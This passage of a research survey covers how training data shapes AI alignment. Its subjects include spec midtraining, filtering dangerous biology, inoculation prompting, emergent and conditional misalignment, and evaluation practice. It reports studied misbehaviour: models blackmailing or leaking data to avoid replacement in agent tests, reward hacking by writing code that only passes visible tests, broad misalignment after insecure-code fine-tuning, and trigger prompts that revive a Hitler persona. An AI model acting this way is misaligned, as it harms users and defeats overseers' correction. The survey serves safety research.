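| Synthetic text of each kind | 5.5 billion tokens, or about 500 million when added late | 340 million tokens |
| Other text in that stage | At least half | None |
| Later training | Fine-tuning and DPO, with safety examples | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, without safety training |
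| Tests of conduct | Two-choice questions | The same questions, plus chat and agent tests |

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Both found an effect on the two-choice questions, and only OpenAI tested chat and agent behaviour. The documents may only teach a model which action an AI would choose in a certain kind of story. That would help it answer two-choice questions about similar stories but have little effect when it is writing code. If so, the 6.9-billion-parameter models should also behave much alike in ordinary conversation. Tice and colleagues released these models, so anyone can check this.

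The amount of text is a weaker explanation, because OpenAI used about two thirds as much as the late-training experiments, which had large effects. A more capable model may need more text, however. OpenAI's models also had less room to improve on the two-choice questions.

The later training is a more plausible reason. Reinforcement learning improved scores on six of the seven chat tests, which may have hidden differences caused by the documents. OpenAI's decision to leave out safety training could matter too. If the documents mainly affect what a model learns from later examples of good behaviour, they would have little effect in a run without such examples.

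### Teaching the reasons before the examples

A method called model spec midtraining relies on that kind of interaction. A model spec is a document in which a developer describes how its models should behave. Developers usually teach the spec by fine-tuning the model on conversations in which the assistant follows it, but the same conversations often fit several principles. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, May 2026) proposed first training the model on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

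Their simplest experiment used conversations about cheese, in which the assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might have these preferences because they value affordable things or because they favour American things. The researchers wrote a spec for each reason and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

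The first copy then preferred affordable items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both effects were weaker in models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations. The loss on those conversations does not distinguish between the two principles, so which one each copy learned depended on what it had already learned about the reasons for its preferences.

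In the main test, which was closer to real use, the model worked as a company's email agent, discovered that it might be replaced, and could leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. Anthropic had earlier found that models across the industry sometimes took harmful actions in such invented dilemmas. The spec for this experiment explained, among other things, how fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The fine-tuning examples were only short conversations with no tools or emails.

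| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B (%) | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68 | 54 |
| Fine-tuning on answers with written reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Spec documents, then fine-tuning | 5 | 7 |

The documents also greatly reduced the number of conversations needed. When the conversations had no written reasoning, models trained with 41 million tokens of documents did as well as others fine-tuned on 40 to 60 times as many conversations. When the conversations included written reasoning, the documents reduced the number needed by a factor of about ten on Qwen3-32B. With the largest sets of these conversations, up to 80,000, the documents no longer gave that model an advantage, because both methods brought harmful actions close to zero. A harder test might still show a difference, but Li, Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that the documents may add little to a large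 amount of reasoning training, which would be consistent with OpenAI's result.

In a discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, the researchers explain that they started the email tests from models that were already chat-trained to find out whether the method worked on finished models. They started the cheese experiment from a base model, which they regard as the normal order. The method can evidently help in both cases, but nobody has compared the two orders on the same test.

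The researchers also compared three specs built around the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another explained the reasons for each, and the third divided them into many detailed rules. Both longer versions reduced harmful actions, but explanations did more to stop models from twisting their rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20 percent of cases with the bare rules, 12 percent with detailed rules and 2 percent with explanations.

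### Making the method work on Gemini

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* applied the same approach to Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers listed desirable traits, generated web-style documents about a Gemini with those traits, and then fine-tuned the model on conversations that demonstrated them. They tested the model in situations unlike the training data, such as playing a therapist whose client keeps describing delusions. The conversations helped on all four of these tests. The documents helped on most of them and often added to the benefit of the conversations.

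The team took many weeks to make this work. Early versions lost important skills, and models trained on the documents learned to list the desired traits before they reliably showed them. Starting from a pretrained model seemed to help, since training a finished assistant on documents can damage its ability to chat or use tools. This damage can look like good behaviour. A model that has forgotten how to use a tool may invent an excuse for not using it, and a test may count the excuse as a refusal to do something harmful.

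Examples that look sensible one at a time can also teach a bad habit. To encourage the model to check what users wanted, the team generated conversations in which it asked for clarification. The model then asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The researchers now have a language model look for recurring patterns across batches of examples and count how common each is. In their documents, they found too many stories in which a character criticises Gemini and then realises Gemini was right.

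*Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that capable models may recognise synthetic documents as fabrications, partly because nothing else in the corpus refers to them, and may come to distrust their developers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' finding that a model can learn to discount an unreliable source gives this worry some support. A reply to the essay cites the newer finding in *Believe It or Not* that the stated source matters little, and recommends telling the model openly that the stories are synthetic. No experiment has yet shown the distrust the essay predicts, but the essay is concerned with models more capable than those tested so far.

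### A trait that faded

Documents can change a model's values, but later training on unrelated subjects can weaken the change. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied compassion for animals because ordinary safety training does little to address it. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 synthetic reports that linked AI assistants with concern for animal welfare, and another on about as many questions with compassionate answers. A language model graded each copy's answers to 26 questions about animals. The researchers then trained both copies on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

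| Unrelated examples afterwards | Trained on documents (%) | Trained on questions and answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 40.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9 | 41.7 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 51.7 |

The documents' large lead had disappeared after 5,000 examples. Both scores rose between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, so the last row doesn't mean that all the compassion had gone. The researchers suspect that the second copy's score rose because the ordinary instructions had a different structure from their own questions and answers about animals. The initial comparison was also uneven, because the first copy trained on 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the second on 0.19 million.

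This quick decline is surprising because Tice and colleagues' effects survived about 4 billion tokens of fine-tuning. Brazilek and Tidmarsh point out that they added documents to a model that was already an assistant, while Tice and colleagues started from a base model. This difference can't be the full explanation, because ordinary fine-tuning also greatly reduced compassion in a separate experiment that started from a base model. The amount of synthetic text may matter more. Even the late-training experiments in *Alignment Pretraining* used about 100 times as much as Brazilek and Tidmarsh did. Those experiments also adjusted the whole model, whereas Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a small set of added parameters.

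Some of the change did last. Models trained on the animal documents also showed more compassion for people than models trained on documents about urban density, and this difference remained after ordinary fine-tuning. A team that adds documents to instil a value should therefore measure that value again after every later stage of training, and should probably include some examples of it in those stages.

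### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering has worked most clearly on specific knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They were concerned about models with downloadable parameters, because anyone can retrain these to remove the safeguards. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, and *Alignment Pretraining* later used their unfiltered model as its ordinary model.

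The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of biological keywords. The strictest version removed every flagged document, or 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the midtraining data. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the training compute.

To avoid testing dangerous knowledge directly, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions about related biology. Many of the questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, so they removed the guessable questions and added a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Their general knowledge showed no clear decline.

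The knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas a few hundred steps usually undo safeguards added after pretraining. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of a forbidden subject. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the knowledge to the filtered models.

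This level of resistance would not stop a determined group with good data. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run many thousands, so the main obstacle would be collecting the text. Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the researchers supplied a paper's abstract containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking prevented this, and the two methods worked best together, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

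The researchers also rewrote the biology papers to include errors and added them to midtraining, expecting this to make the models even more ignorant. This had no convincing benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores, possibly because the false papers still taught them what a correct answer tends to look like.

If a few documents are enough to teach a model something unwanted, a filter has to catch nearly all such documents. Other researchers have found that a small, fixed number of documents can implant a behaviour in a model regardless of corpus size. More encouragingly, Rathi and Radford found that filtering out medical knowledge became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, even though their classifiers made mistakes.

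### When bad data makes correction easier

Filtering out offensive text is less clearly useful. Li, Chen and colleagues (*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, 2025) trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an often offensive message board, which made up as much as 25 percent of the data. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which involves finding a direction in the model's activations that separates toxic from harmless text and pushing the activations away from the toxic side as the model writes.

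The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10 percent 4chan posts. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and the loss on ordinary web text shows how much each correction damaged the model.

| Correction | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
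| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained with 4chan posts was more toxic than the clean model before correction, but less toxic after any of the corrections. Weak steering of this model brought toxicity lower than strong steering of the clean model, and did far less damage to general predictions. Strong steering also cut the success rate of an automated attack from 80 to 46 percent on the clean model and from 82 to 38.5 percent on the one trained with 4chan posts.

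The proposed explanation is that a model trained on little toxic text represents toxicity using directions that it also uses for other concepts. Suppressing toxicity would then disturb those concepts too. With more examples, the model can represent toxicity with a more distinct direction. One result supports this explanation: simple classifiers recognised toxic text slightly better from the activations of a model trained with 4chan posts than from those of a model trained without them.

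The benefit stopped growing at about 10 percent, and above that share, toxicity after steering began to rise again. The researchers chose 10 percent using results from the same test, and the right share for a large model could be very different. These models also trained on fewer than 26 billion tokens. The result is a reason to test a production model's toxicity filter together with the planned post-training, but it does not justify adding abusive text to the training data.

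O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for knowledge but fails for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Precise facts appear in relatively few documents, but a model can pick up a general tendency from many sources and may need to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it. Several results fit this distinction. In *Safety Pretraining*, for example, training only on the safest pages made a model less safe after fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford, by contrast, found that models without medical knowledge learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones, so refusing a request does not seem to require knowing the answer.

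However, this distinction does not always hold. In *Alignment Pretraining*, removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices, which look more like a tendency than a set of facts.

### Why deleting fine-tuning examples often fails

Developers often fine-tune a model, called the student, on answers written by another model, called the teacher. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* reported that deleting the answers that show an unwanted trait works surprisingly badly as a way to keep that trait out of the student. This matters because, according to Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, most of Gemini's safety-related traits seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, with little contribution from reinforcement learning. The researchers do not assume this holds for other model families.

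One study examined three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. The model expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was really 2026, and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. The researchers took 10,000 prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, a model without these traits, and collected answers from different teachers. They then fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set of answers.

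The student still doubted the date and resorted to blackmail when trained on answers from the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro. These traits largely disappeared when it was trained on the original Olmo answers or on answers from two other companies' models. The prompts were the same, so the answers must have caused the difference. Distress, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed and depended little on which model wrote the answers.

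The researchers then looked for the examples responsible. Of the 10,000 prompts, 734 had an answer that mentioned a date and 540 had one that involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to the date prompts with Olmo's removed most of the confusion about dates, and doing the same for the role-play prompts removed most of the blackmail. Deleting those prompts instead had almost no effect on either trait.

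A plausible explanation is that deletion leaves the student with no example of what to do instead. It then has to infer how to handle dates from Gemini's thousands of other answers, which may contain milder signs of the same habit or suggest the kind of assistant that would have that habit. A replacement gives the student a different response to learn from. This may also explain why adding aligned documents in *Alignment Pretraining* worked much better than removing text about AI.

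The experiments do not show how the remaining answers pass on the trait. One possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from unrelated data, but this normally requires both models to start from the same initial parameters, which Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash do not. Students also doubted the date less often than their teachers and blackmailed more often, so they did not simply copy them. The blackmail results should be interpreted with some caution, since Olmo may avoid blackmail only because it fails to notice the opportunity.

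Even a very small set of answers can change a model's behavior. Blackmail increased when the researchers used Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts that Gemini or Olmo had refused, and Olmo's answers for all the rest. There would be little reason to filter out a refusal.

The choice of model to write pretraining-style documents may also affect what a model trained on them learns. Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave three models the same templates for documents about animals. Training on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's documents led to a compassion score of 46.7 percent, compared with 38.4 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3 percent for Grok 4 Fast's. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also judged the answers and may have favoured those that resembled its own writing.

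A team that trains a model on another model's answers should therefore test that teacher for unwanted traits before generating any data. If a trait still appears in the student, replacing the suspect answers with a different teacher's makes more sense than deleting them. Google DeepMind points out that the same process can also be used to pass on good traits. Once a team has given a teacher a good trait, for example through reinforcement learning, fine-tuning later models on the teacher's answers should make that trait easier to pass on.

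## Changing the instructions that surround fine-tuning examples

Replacing bad answers with better ones requires another teacher model or people to write them. A team can instead keep every answer and change the prompts, because what a model learns from a bad answer depends partly on whether the prompt includes an instruction to give one.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers to ordinary programming requests. The code in every answer had a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20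 percent of the time, and 65 percent of the time when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

The original study also had two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither made models broadly misaligned. Since the teaching dataset had the same answers as the harmful one, the difference must come from the prompts. Betley and colleagues suggested that a well-meaning assistant might write insecure code for a teacher, but that writing it unasked implies bad intentions.

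Other narrow datasets have similar effects. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of prompts on other subjects. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more prone to it. Models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90 percent of the task performance. Lowering the learning rate removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment.

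Such different results are hard to compare. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the misalignment rate depends on the dataset, the model and the training setup, and that two models with the same rate may misbehave in entirely different ways.

### The share of bad examples

Real fine-tuning data would rarely contain only bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues therefore mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, first on their own and then with a system message that asked for the answer in a code-like format. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

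| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, plain questions | GPT-4o, code-like format | GPT-4.1, plain questions | GPT-4.1, code-like format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | below 0.4 | 22.3 | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90 percent | below 0.4 | 25.0 | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

Mixing one ordinary conversation into the training data for every nine insecure answers was enough to make the models look safe on plain questions. When the questions used the code-like format, GPT-4o was nearly as misaligned after training on 20 percent insecure code as on 90 percent, and even 5 percent had some effect. These results are averages, and the pattern varied by question. On some questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell as the share rose further, and extra training runs confirmed that this was not chance.

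The labelled documents in the first section suggest why dilution works this way. When all the training answers are bad, nothing in the data trains the model to behave well elsewhere. Once good conversations are added, the model can lower its loss by behaving badly only in contexts that look like the bad examples.

The two kinds of example can look similar. In another dataset, a fifth of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. GPT-4o fine-tuned on these gave no misaligned answers to plain questions, but on maritime-themed versions of three of the questions, 1.4 to 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned.

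### How far the misalignment spreads

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) wrote harmful answers for every combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), then fine-tuned a model on each combination. Misalignment spread more readily to the same task in a new subject than to a new task. A model trained to give harmful medical advice is therefore more likely to give harmful financial advice than to write a harmful medical summary.

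Pretraining can affect this spread. To control all of a model's data, Askin and colleagues invented an artificial language in which every task had two acceptable answers, one of which they called misaligned. They pretrained small models on data containing different proportions of misaligned answers, trained each model to always give the other answer, and then fine-tuned it to give the misaligned answer on a single task in a single subject.

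For the hardest task, increasing the share in pretraining from 32.5 to 100 percent raised the spread to other subjects from about 7 to 15 percent. For the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15 and 18 percent. So on hard tasks, the alignment stage did not remove every effect of the earlier data. But the "misaligned" answers were harmless strings, so the result may not apply to real misconduct.

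### Asking for the unwanted trait

The teaching dataset needed a different justification in each request. Inoculation prompting uses a simpler instruction that asks directly for the unwanted trait. Two papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* described the method in October 2025, one by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues and the other by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues.

The team first identifies an unwanted trait in the training answers and writes several instructions that ask for it. It tries these on the model before fine-tuning and picks the one that brings out the trait most strongly. It then adds that instruction to the training prompts, leaves the answers unchanged and fine-tunes as usual. The instruction is absent when people use the finished model.

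Suppose the answers come from a programmer who cheats by writing code that does nothing except pass the visible test. The table shows an invented example, with an instruction adapted from Wichers and colleagues.

| Stage | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Write a function that returns the largest number in a list. Test: [3, 9, 4] gives 9. | A function that always returns 9 |
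| Inoculated fine-tuning | The same, plus "Your code should only work on the provided test case" | The same function |
| Use | Write a function that reverses a word. Test: "star" gives "rats". | Ideally, a function that reverses any word |

Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 base model entirely on cheating answers of this kind. All four of their inoculation prompts worked better than training the model normally and then asking for a general solution when using it. With two of them, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before fine-tuning. It could still learn from the cheating answers how to follow instructions and write valid Python. Unrelated instructions, such as one about capital letters, worked much worse.

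The method also reduced flattery in a mathematics tutor, abuse in replies to Reddit posts, and reliance on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews. How strongly an instruction brought out the trait before training helped predict how well it worked in training, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. This test did not help with the Qwen 2 base model, which did not follow the instructions before training. In the tutoring experiment, changing only the word "behave" to "respond" made an instruction much less effective.

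Tan and colleagues showed that the method can keep a model from learning one trait in the training data while it still learns another. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English but still often used capitals. In a second test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish half had the instruction. The model then answered new questions in French.

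For emergent misalignment, the inoculation was a single sentence telling the model that it was malicious. This greatly reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, cheating on tests and, surprisingly, unpopular tastes in art and music. The instruction limited how far the training generalized, but models trained on insecure code still wrote it when the instruction was removed. A team that wants secure code therefore has to ask for insecure code in the training instruction as well, or correct the code in the examples.

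### Why the instruction helps

The proposed mechanism is that an instruction can make the training answer more likely in advance, which reduces the loss and the gradient. Suppose a model can give either a normal answer or a malicious one, and the malicious one has a probability of 0.01. If the training answer is malicious, the loss is 6.6 bits, and the gradient on the model's score for that answer has size 1 − 0.01, or 0.99. If an instruction has already raised the probability to 0.90, the loss is 0.15 bits and the gradient has size 0.10. Training then changes the parameters much less, including those that affect the model's behaviour in other conversations.

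Experiments by Tan and colleagues support this account. An instruction that accurately described the flaws in the code prevented emergent misalignment, but a similarly worded one that didn't mention flaws did not. They also taught a small Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. In later fine-tuning, telling the model that it was Bob reduced how much it learned to speak Spanish about as much as directly instructing it to speak Spanish. A character called Alice, who wrote in capitals, had a weaker effect. The effect of an instruction seems to depend on what the model already associates with it.

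An appendix by Wichers and colleagues turns the idea into a simple model. Let T be the level of a trait, measured in one of two contexts: neutral, or with the instruction. They assume that training with the instruction brings the trait, in that context, to the level T* found in the training answers. The ratio

k = (change in the neutral context) / (change with the instruction)

describes how much of the training effect carries over when the instruction is gone. This gives

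T after training, neutral = T before, neutral + k · (T* − T before, with instruction)

At k = 1 the whole effect carries over, and at k = 0.5 half of it does. The levels below are invented.

| Trait | Before, neutral | Before, with instruction | In training answers | After, neutral, k = 1 | After, neutral, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, strong instruction | 0.05 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
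| Cheating, weak instruction | 0.05 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Valid code, unaffected by the instruction | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Valid code, also improved by the instruction | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Ordinary fine-tuning would bring cheating to 1.00 and valid code to 0.90. The strong instruction prevents most of the cheating because it leaves little to learn. A low k reduces cheating further but also loses half of the improvement in valid code, so a low k is not an advantage in itself. In the last row, the instruction brings out both the wanted skill and the unwanted trait, so the model learns little of either.

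Wichers and colleagues found both outcomes when they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini. When the training answers were playful and brief, asking for brevity kept the model from learning to be brief and preserved almost all of the playfulness. When the answers were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness kept the model from learning either trait, because playful answers tend to be empathetic too. Across 32 trait measurements, k was close to 1 and somewhat lower for large effects. These were mild stylistic traits, so k could be quite different for misconduct.

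### The result from reinforcement learning

Both October papers covered only supervised fine-tuning. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on models that learned to cheat for high scores on programming tasks during reinforcement learning and became broadly misaligned as a result. According to Dubiński and colleagues, telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, and Anthropic has begun using the method to train its Claude models.

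The Anthropic researchers also tried to get the same benefit with less effort by rewriting the prompts in finished transcripts to permit cheating, then using those transcripts for supervised fine-tuning. The model was still misaligned, especially when it acted as an agent. The success in reinforcement learning therefore does not show that a team can repair an existing dataset by adding a sentence to its prompts.

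### Misalignment that returns in familiar contexts

The formula with k assumes that, after training, the unwanted trait is at its full level whenever the instruction is present. Inoculation therefore leaves a model that behaves well by default but badly in at least one context. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment and found that it also appears in contexts a team might not think to test.

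After fine-tuning on insecure code with the instruction about being malicious, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under several harmless system messages, including some that were only requests for honesty. These messages had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. Even after training on the teaching dataset, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when the questions had a classroom framing, compared with only 0.3 percent for GPT-4o.

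In the most extreme case, the training data included 90 harmless answers that matched the life of Adolf Hitler, all in an unusual format. When a question used that format, the model trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler in 31 percent of its answers. Inoculation reduced this to almost nothing in most runs, but restoring the training instruction raised it to nearly 100 percent. Instructions with the opposite meaning could also bring the persona back, though results varied widely between runs. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, and only close variants of it revived the persona, but nobody can yet predict which instructions will be safe.

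Training on good examples after the bad ones leaves much less misalignment than mixing the two. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations, the model gave misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time with the code-like format. That is about ten times the rate on plain questions, but far below the 22 percent or more for models trained on the mixed datasets. Good examples may work better when they come last because they directly correct a misaligned model, whereas a model trained on a mixture can learn from the start to separate the two contexts. Askin and colleagues also found that good examples of almost any task brought misalignment close to zero, though they did not look for hidden triggers. In the more worrying Anthropic case, safety training on conversations removed misalignment from conversational tests, but up to 70 percent of it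 remained on some agent tasks.

The results also suggest why inoculation worked better in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers. A model assigns higher probability to its own answers than to another model's. To imitate this, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers and, for comparison, on Qwen's. With the training instruction restored, 11.6 percent of GPT-4.1's responses were misaligned after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6 percent after training on Qwen's. Training on a model's own answers also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B.

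Including written reasoning in the training answers also helped. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 18.4 percent after training on another model's plain answers and 3.1 percent when the answers included reasoning. The reasoning often included an explanation that the user wanted a wrong answer, but this can't account for all of the improvement, because the rate was still only 6.3 percent when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept the empty markers around it.

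### Similar hidden states

In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) studied why only some prompts bring the misalignment back. They fine-tuned 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on five sets of harmful advice, with an inoculation prompt. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2 percent of the time by default and 48.1 percent of the time when they restored the training instruction.

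They recorded the model's hidden state (its activations just before it begins to answer) on many test prompts and measured how similar each one was to the average hidden state on the training examples. The table gives the rank correlation between this similarity and how strongly a prompt brought the trait back. It also includes a second experiment, in which the suppressed trait was writing in capitals.

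| Trait and model | Similar hidden states | Similar text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7 billion parameters | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14 billion parameters | 0.92 | −0.19 |

A prompt can therefore be risky even if it looks nothing like the training instruction. A team with access to the model's internals could rank thousands of candidate prompts by how similar their hidden states are to those the training instruction produces, then test the closest ones. Kwon and colleagues did not test whether changing the hidden states changes the behaviour, so the similarity may be correlated with the behaviour without causing it.

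### Training the model to ignore the instruction

If an inoculated model behaves well without the instruction, a team can use that behaviour to correct it. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, collected 200 answers from an inoculated model without the instruction. They then put the instruction back in front of each prompt and fine-tuned the model to give the same answers as before. This lowers

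−log P(answer given without the instruction | instruction, prompt)

and so teaches the model that the instruction should make no difference.

The experiments used three Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports. When the training instruction was restored to the prompt, the inoculated models gave misaligned answers 28.9 to 40.4 percent of the time. Consistency training cut these rates by 96 to 100 percent. A version that first discarded misaligned answers used only about 126 examples and worked about as well. Training on 200 ordinary instructions instead gave only part of the improvement, so additional fine-tuning alone does not explain the full gain.

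The correction also worked for wording that the models had not seen in consistency training. On the sports dataset, paraphrases and indirect versions of the instruction produced misalignment at most 3 percent of the time. But after training on medical or financial advice, the strongest general request for malice still had a noticeable effect.

This is the most promising repair so far, and it takes few resources. It needs a model whose default answers are already good, because otherwise it would spread bad ones. Developers also need to know the training instruction, which they do if they wrote it themselves. But when a few bad examples in a large dataset cause conditional misalignment, there is no known trigger to train against.

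### Inoculation during midtraining

The meanings of ordinary words can overlap with a user's prompt. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this overlap in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* by inventing a token that appears nowhere else. A new token can't explain a trait to the model until earlier training has given it a meaning. Like model spec midtraining, the method supplies that meaning through synthetic documents, which describe AI systems that misbehave for research purposes in a special mode marked by the token and behave well everywhere else.

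The researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron base model from NVIDIA on 300 million tokens of these documents and another 300 million of old pretraining data. After teaching it to chat, they fine-tuned it on about 18,000 conversations containing risky medical, financial and sports advice, using a system message that put the model in the special mode. They then tested it without the token.

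| Training | Misalignment on similar questions | Misalignment on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same fine-tuning, no special documents | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| With documents about the special mode | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The model still learned harmless features of the training answers, such as writing in German. But ordinary inoculation prompting, which requires no midtraining, produced less misalignment than the new method on similar questions and about the same amount on the other tests. The new method was also sensitive to its settings. It did not work reliably on a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results on one with 550 billion. It worked less well with 1.8 billion tokens of documents than with 300 million, possibly because the model retained the misconduct better than the condition attached to it.

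The new token also failed to contain the misconduct. System messages that described a similar mode in ordinary words raised misalignment to between 0.38 and 0.51 on similar questions, and to between 0.27 and 0.37 on the other tests. Before the risky fine-tuning, the same messages had almost no effect.

The method did better than inoculation prompting in one reinforcement-learning experiment that rewarded only dangerous advice. With the broadest set of documents, every run showed almost no misalignment outside the special mode, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one run. Inoculation prompting did better when the reward also depended on following formatting instructions. In that experiment, the models trained on special documents became more misaligned when a test question included similar formatting instructions. They had apparently learned to associate bad advice with the format,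 although the training was meant to tie it to the token.

### What an evaluator has to test

A low rate of misalignment on standard questions is weak evidence that fine-tuning was safe. An evaluator also has to put features of the training data into the test prompts, including the subject, the answer format and any added instruction. For an inoculated model, the tests should cover the exact instruction, paraphrases of it, its opposite, and harmless messages about the assistant's character. Someone without the training data is unlikely to guess all of these, so a developer that wants a meaningful outside evaluation has to share the data or describe it in detail.

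The tests should use the same kinds of task as the fine-tuning data but on new subjects, since misalignment spreads most easily to such tasks. If the model will act as an agent, the tests should also include agent tasks, because Anthropic's conversational tests missed most of the misalignment that remained on some agent tasks.

Each test needs to compare the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning and with one fine-tuned on similar but harmless examples. The evaluator also has to distinguish misconduct from lost ability, because a damaged model can give bad advice by being wrong. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* therefore counts only harmful behaviour that falls outside the fine-tuning subject and reflects a real change in conduct.

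If a model's answers are misaligned 0.41 percent of the time, an evaluator needs about 730 independent answers for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. Evaluators should report results for each question and prompt, since an average can hide a single context in which the model fails often. If a method's results vary between training runs, the evaluator has to test the copy that people will use.
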